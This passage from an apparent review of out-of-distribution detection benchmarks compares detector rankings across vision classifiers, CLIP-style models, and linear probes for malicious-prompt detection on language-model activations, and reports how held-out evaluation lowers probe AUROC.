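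They also tried choosing the constant with held-out classes. On CIFAR-100, the chosen value varied about tenfold depending on which classes they held out, and the tuned detector did worse than VarRatio.

### Vision-language and language models

Rankings can also change when no tuning outliers are involved. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, compared seven detectors for vision-language models such as CLIP, using 17 datasets as the familiar data. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of these datasets. They also compared three vision-language models in 13 test settings, and the best of five detectors depended on the model in seven of those settings.

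One of the seven detectors, NegLabel, does use a kind of stand-in for outliers: it compares each image with words from the WordNet database as well as with the familiar class names. Relative to MCM, a similar detector without the extra words, it lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. NegLabel selects its words to suit the familiar classes, yet about 90% of the words it selected for the digits were the same as for ImageNet. Words that represent outliers well for one familiar dataset can evidently be a poor choice for another.

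How the classifier was trained also affects the results. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-50s but trained differently. No detector was best for all of them. If detectors rank differently in two papers, the cause may therefore be the classifiers rather than the tuning outliers.

For language models, the closest equivalent to OD-test concerns a related task, detecting malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin compared the usual test, which pools the datasets and holds back some of the prompts, with one that holds back a whole dataset at a time. AUROC fell from 99.6% to 91.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and by 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models.

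Some of these datasets contain only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a classifier can do well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. However, the loss was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin also tried standard remedies, such as giving some training samples more weight, but none eliminated the loss.
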